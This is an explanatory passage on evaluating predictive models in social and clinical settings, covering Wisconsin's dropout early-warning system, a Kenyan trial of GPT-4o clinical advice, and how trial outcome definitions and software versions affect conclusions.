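From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools could look up the scores online, and counsellors mainly used them to decide which new students to help first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined four cohorts totalling about 215,000 students. The predictions ranked students well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate and fewer than 70% of those rated high.

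To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity*, which takes advantage of a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each predicted chance of graduating, and called a student high-risk if the total, $u$, was below 0.785. Two students with totals of 0.784 and 0.786 are practically the same, but schools were supposed to help the first one sooner. The effect of the high-risk category at the cut-off is

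$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid u = 0.785],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 if not. The estimate was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The category may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. The method also says nothing about students far from the cut-off, including those at the greatest risk.

The department wanted more students to graduate and the model predicted graduation, so the label was not obviously the problem. But the schools needed to know who would benefit from help, and the students most likely to drop out are not necessarily the ones a tutor or counsellor can keep in school. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the schools also lacked guidance and resources, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools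 did in response to the scores. Without those records, researchers can't tell whether the warnings were useless or whether nobody acted on them.

Being labeled high-risk could also harm students. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former student as saying, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." If the label discouraged some students while bringing tutoring to others, the estimate would combine the two effects.

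Perdomo and colleagues argue that individual scores may not have been needed. Within a school, students' own records added little to the prediction, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They calculate that choosing students by school and district would have raised graduation rates at least as much as the individual scores did. The calculation assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate, and it may not apply to places less segregated than Wisconsin.

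### Other reasons for a disappointing trial

A prediction improves an outcome only if it reaches someone who doesn't already know it, that person acts on it, and the action works. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and a model flags 80, but doctors already suspect sepsis in 40 of those. If staff act on half of the other 40 alerts, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of the patients who get it, the model saves one life on average. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would increase that to 1.5, even if doctors suspected sepsis in none of the 20 additional patients. Having staff act on every alert from the original model would increase it to two.

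*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured several of these steps. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The model read the officers' notes as they typed and commented automatically. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the group with advice. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics also found fewer errors with a nearly identical tool.

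The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with advice and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in 28.4%. Ignored advice therefore probably explains part of the result. Another likely reason is that failures were rarer than expected, which left little room for improvement and made a modest benefit hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial of hospital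 stays and deaths might have needed more than 100,000 patients.

The target is the most likely problem when staff act on the predictions, the treatment is known to work for other patients, and the trial is large enough to detect an effect, but the outcome still doesn't change. The model may be selecting people whom the treatment can't help, as the German insurer's software seems to have done.

### Trial outcomes are labels too

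Researchers have to define "better" as something a trial can count. In Kenya, they counted a combination of events that experts judged to be treatment failures within 14 days, which could miss the benefit of a diabetes diagnosis that prevents harm ten years later. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial whose main outcome, "advanced breast cancer", includes any interval cancer, even a small one that has not spread. Deaths can also be counted in different ways. Of 18 studies in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, 11 counted deaths in hospital and six counted deaths within 28 or 30 days. A hospital that discharged dying patients sooner would look better by the first measure but not by the second.

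A trial can therefore have target specification bias too. Core outcome sets reduce this risk by giving patients a say in what trials measure, but they don't remove it. A trial still has an important advantage over a test against labels. It compares groups with and without the model, so it captures effects the developers never thought to predict.

Trials are also slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one moment, since newer models may reason better. Their finding about officers ignoring good advice may hold for longer, because a better model won't necessarily be more persuasive.

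A hospital that wants to use a newer version of the software than the one tested in a trial usually has to rely on accuracy again. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers, which screening had missed (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version).
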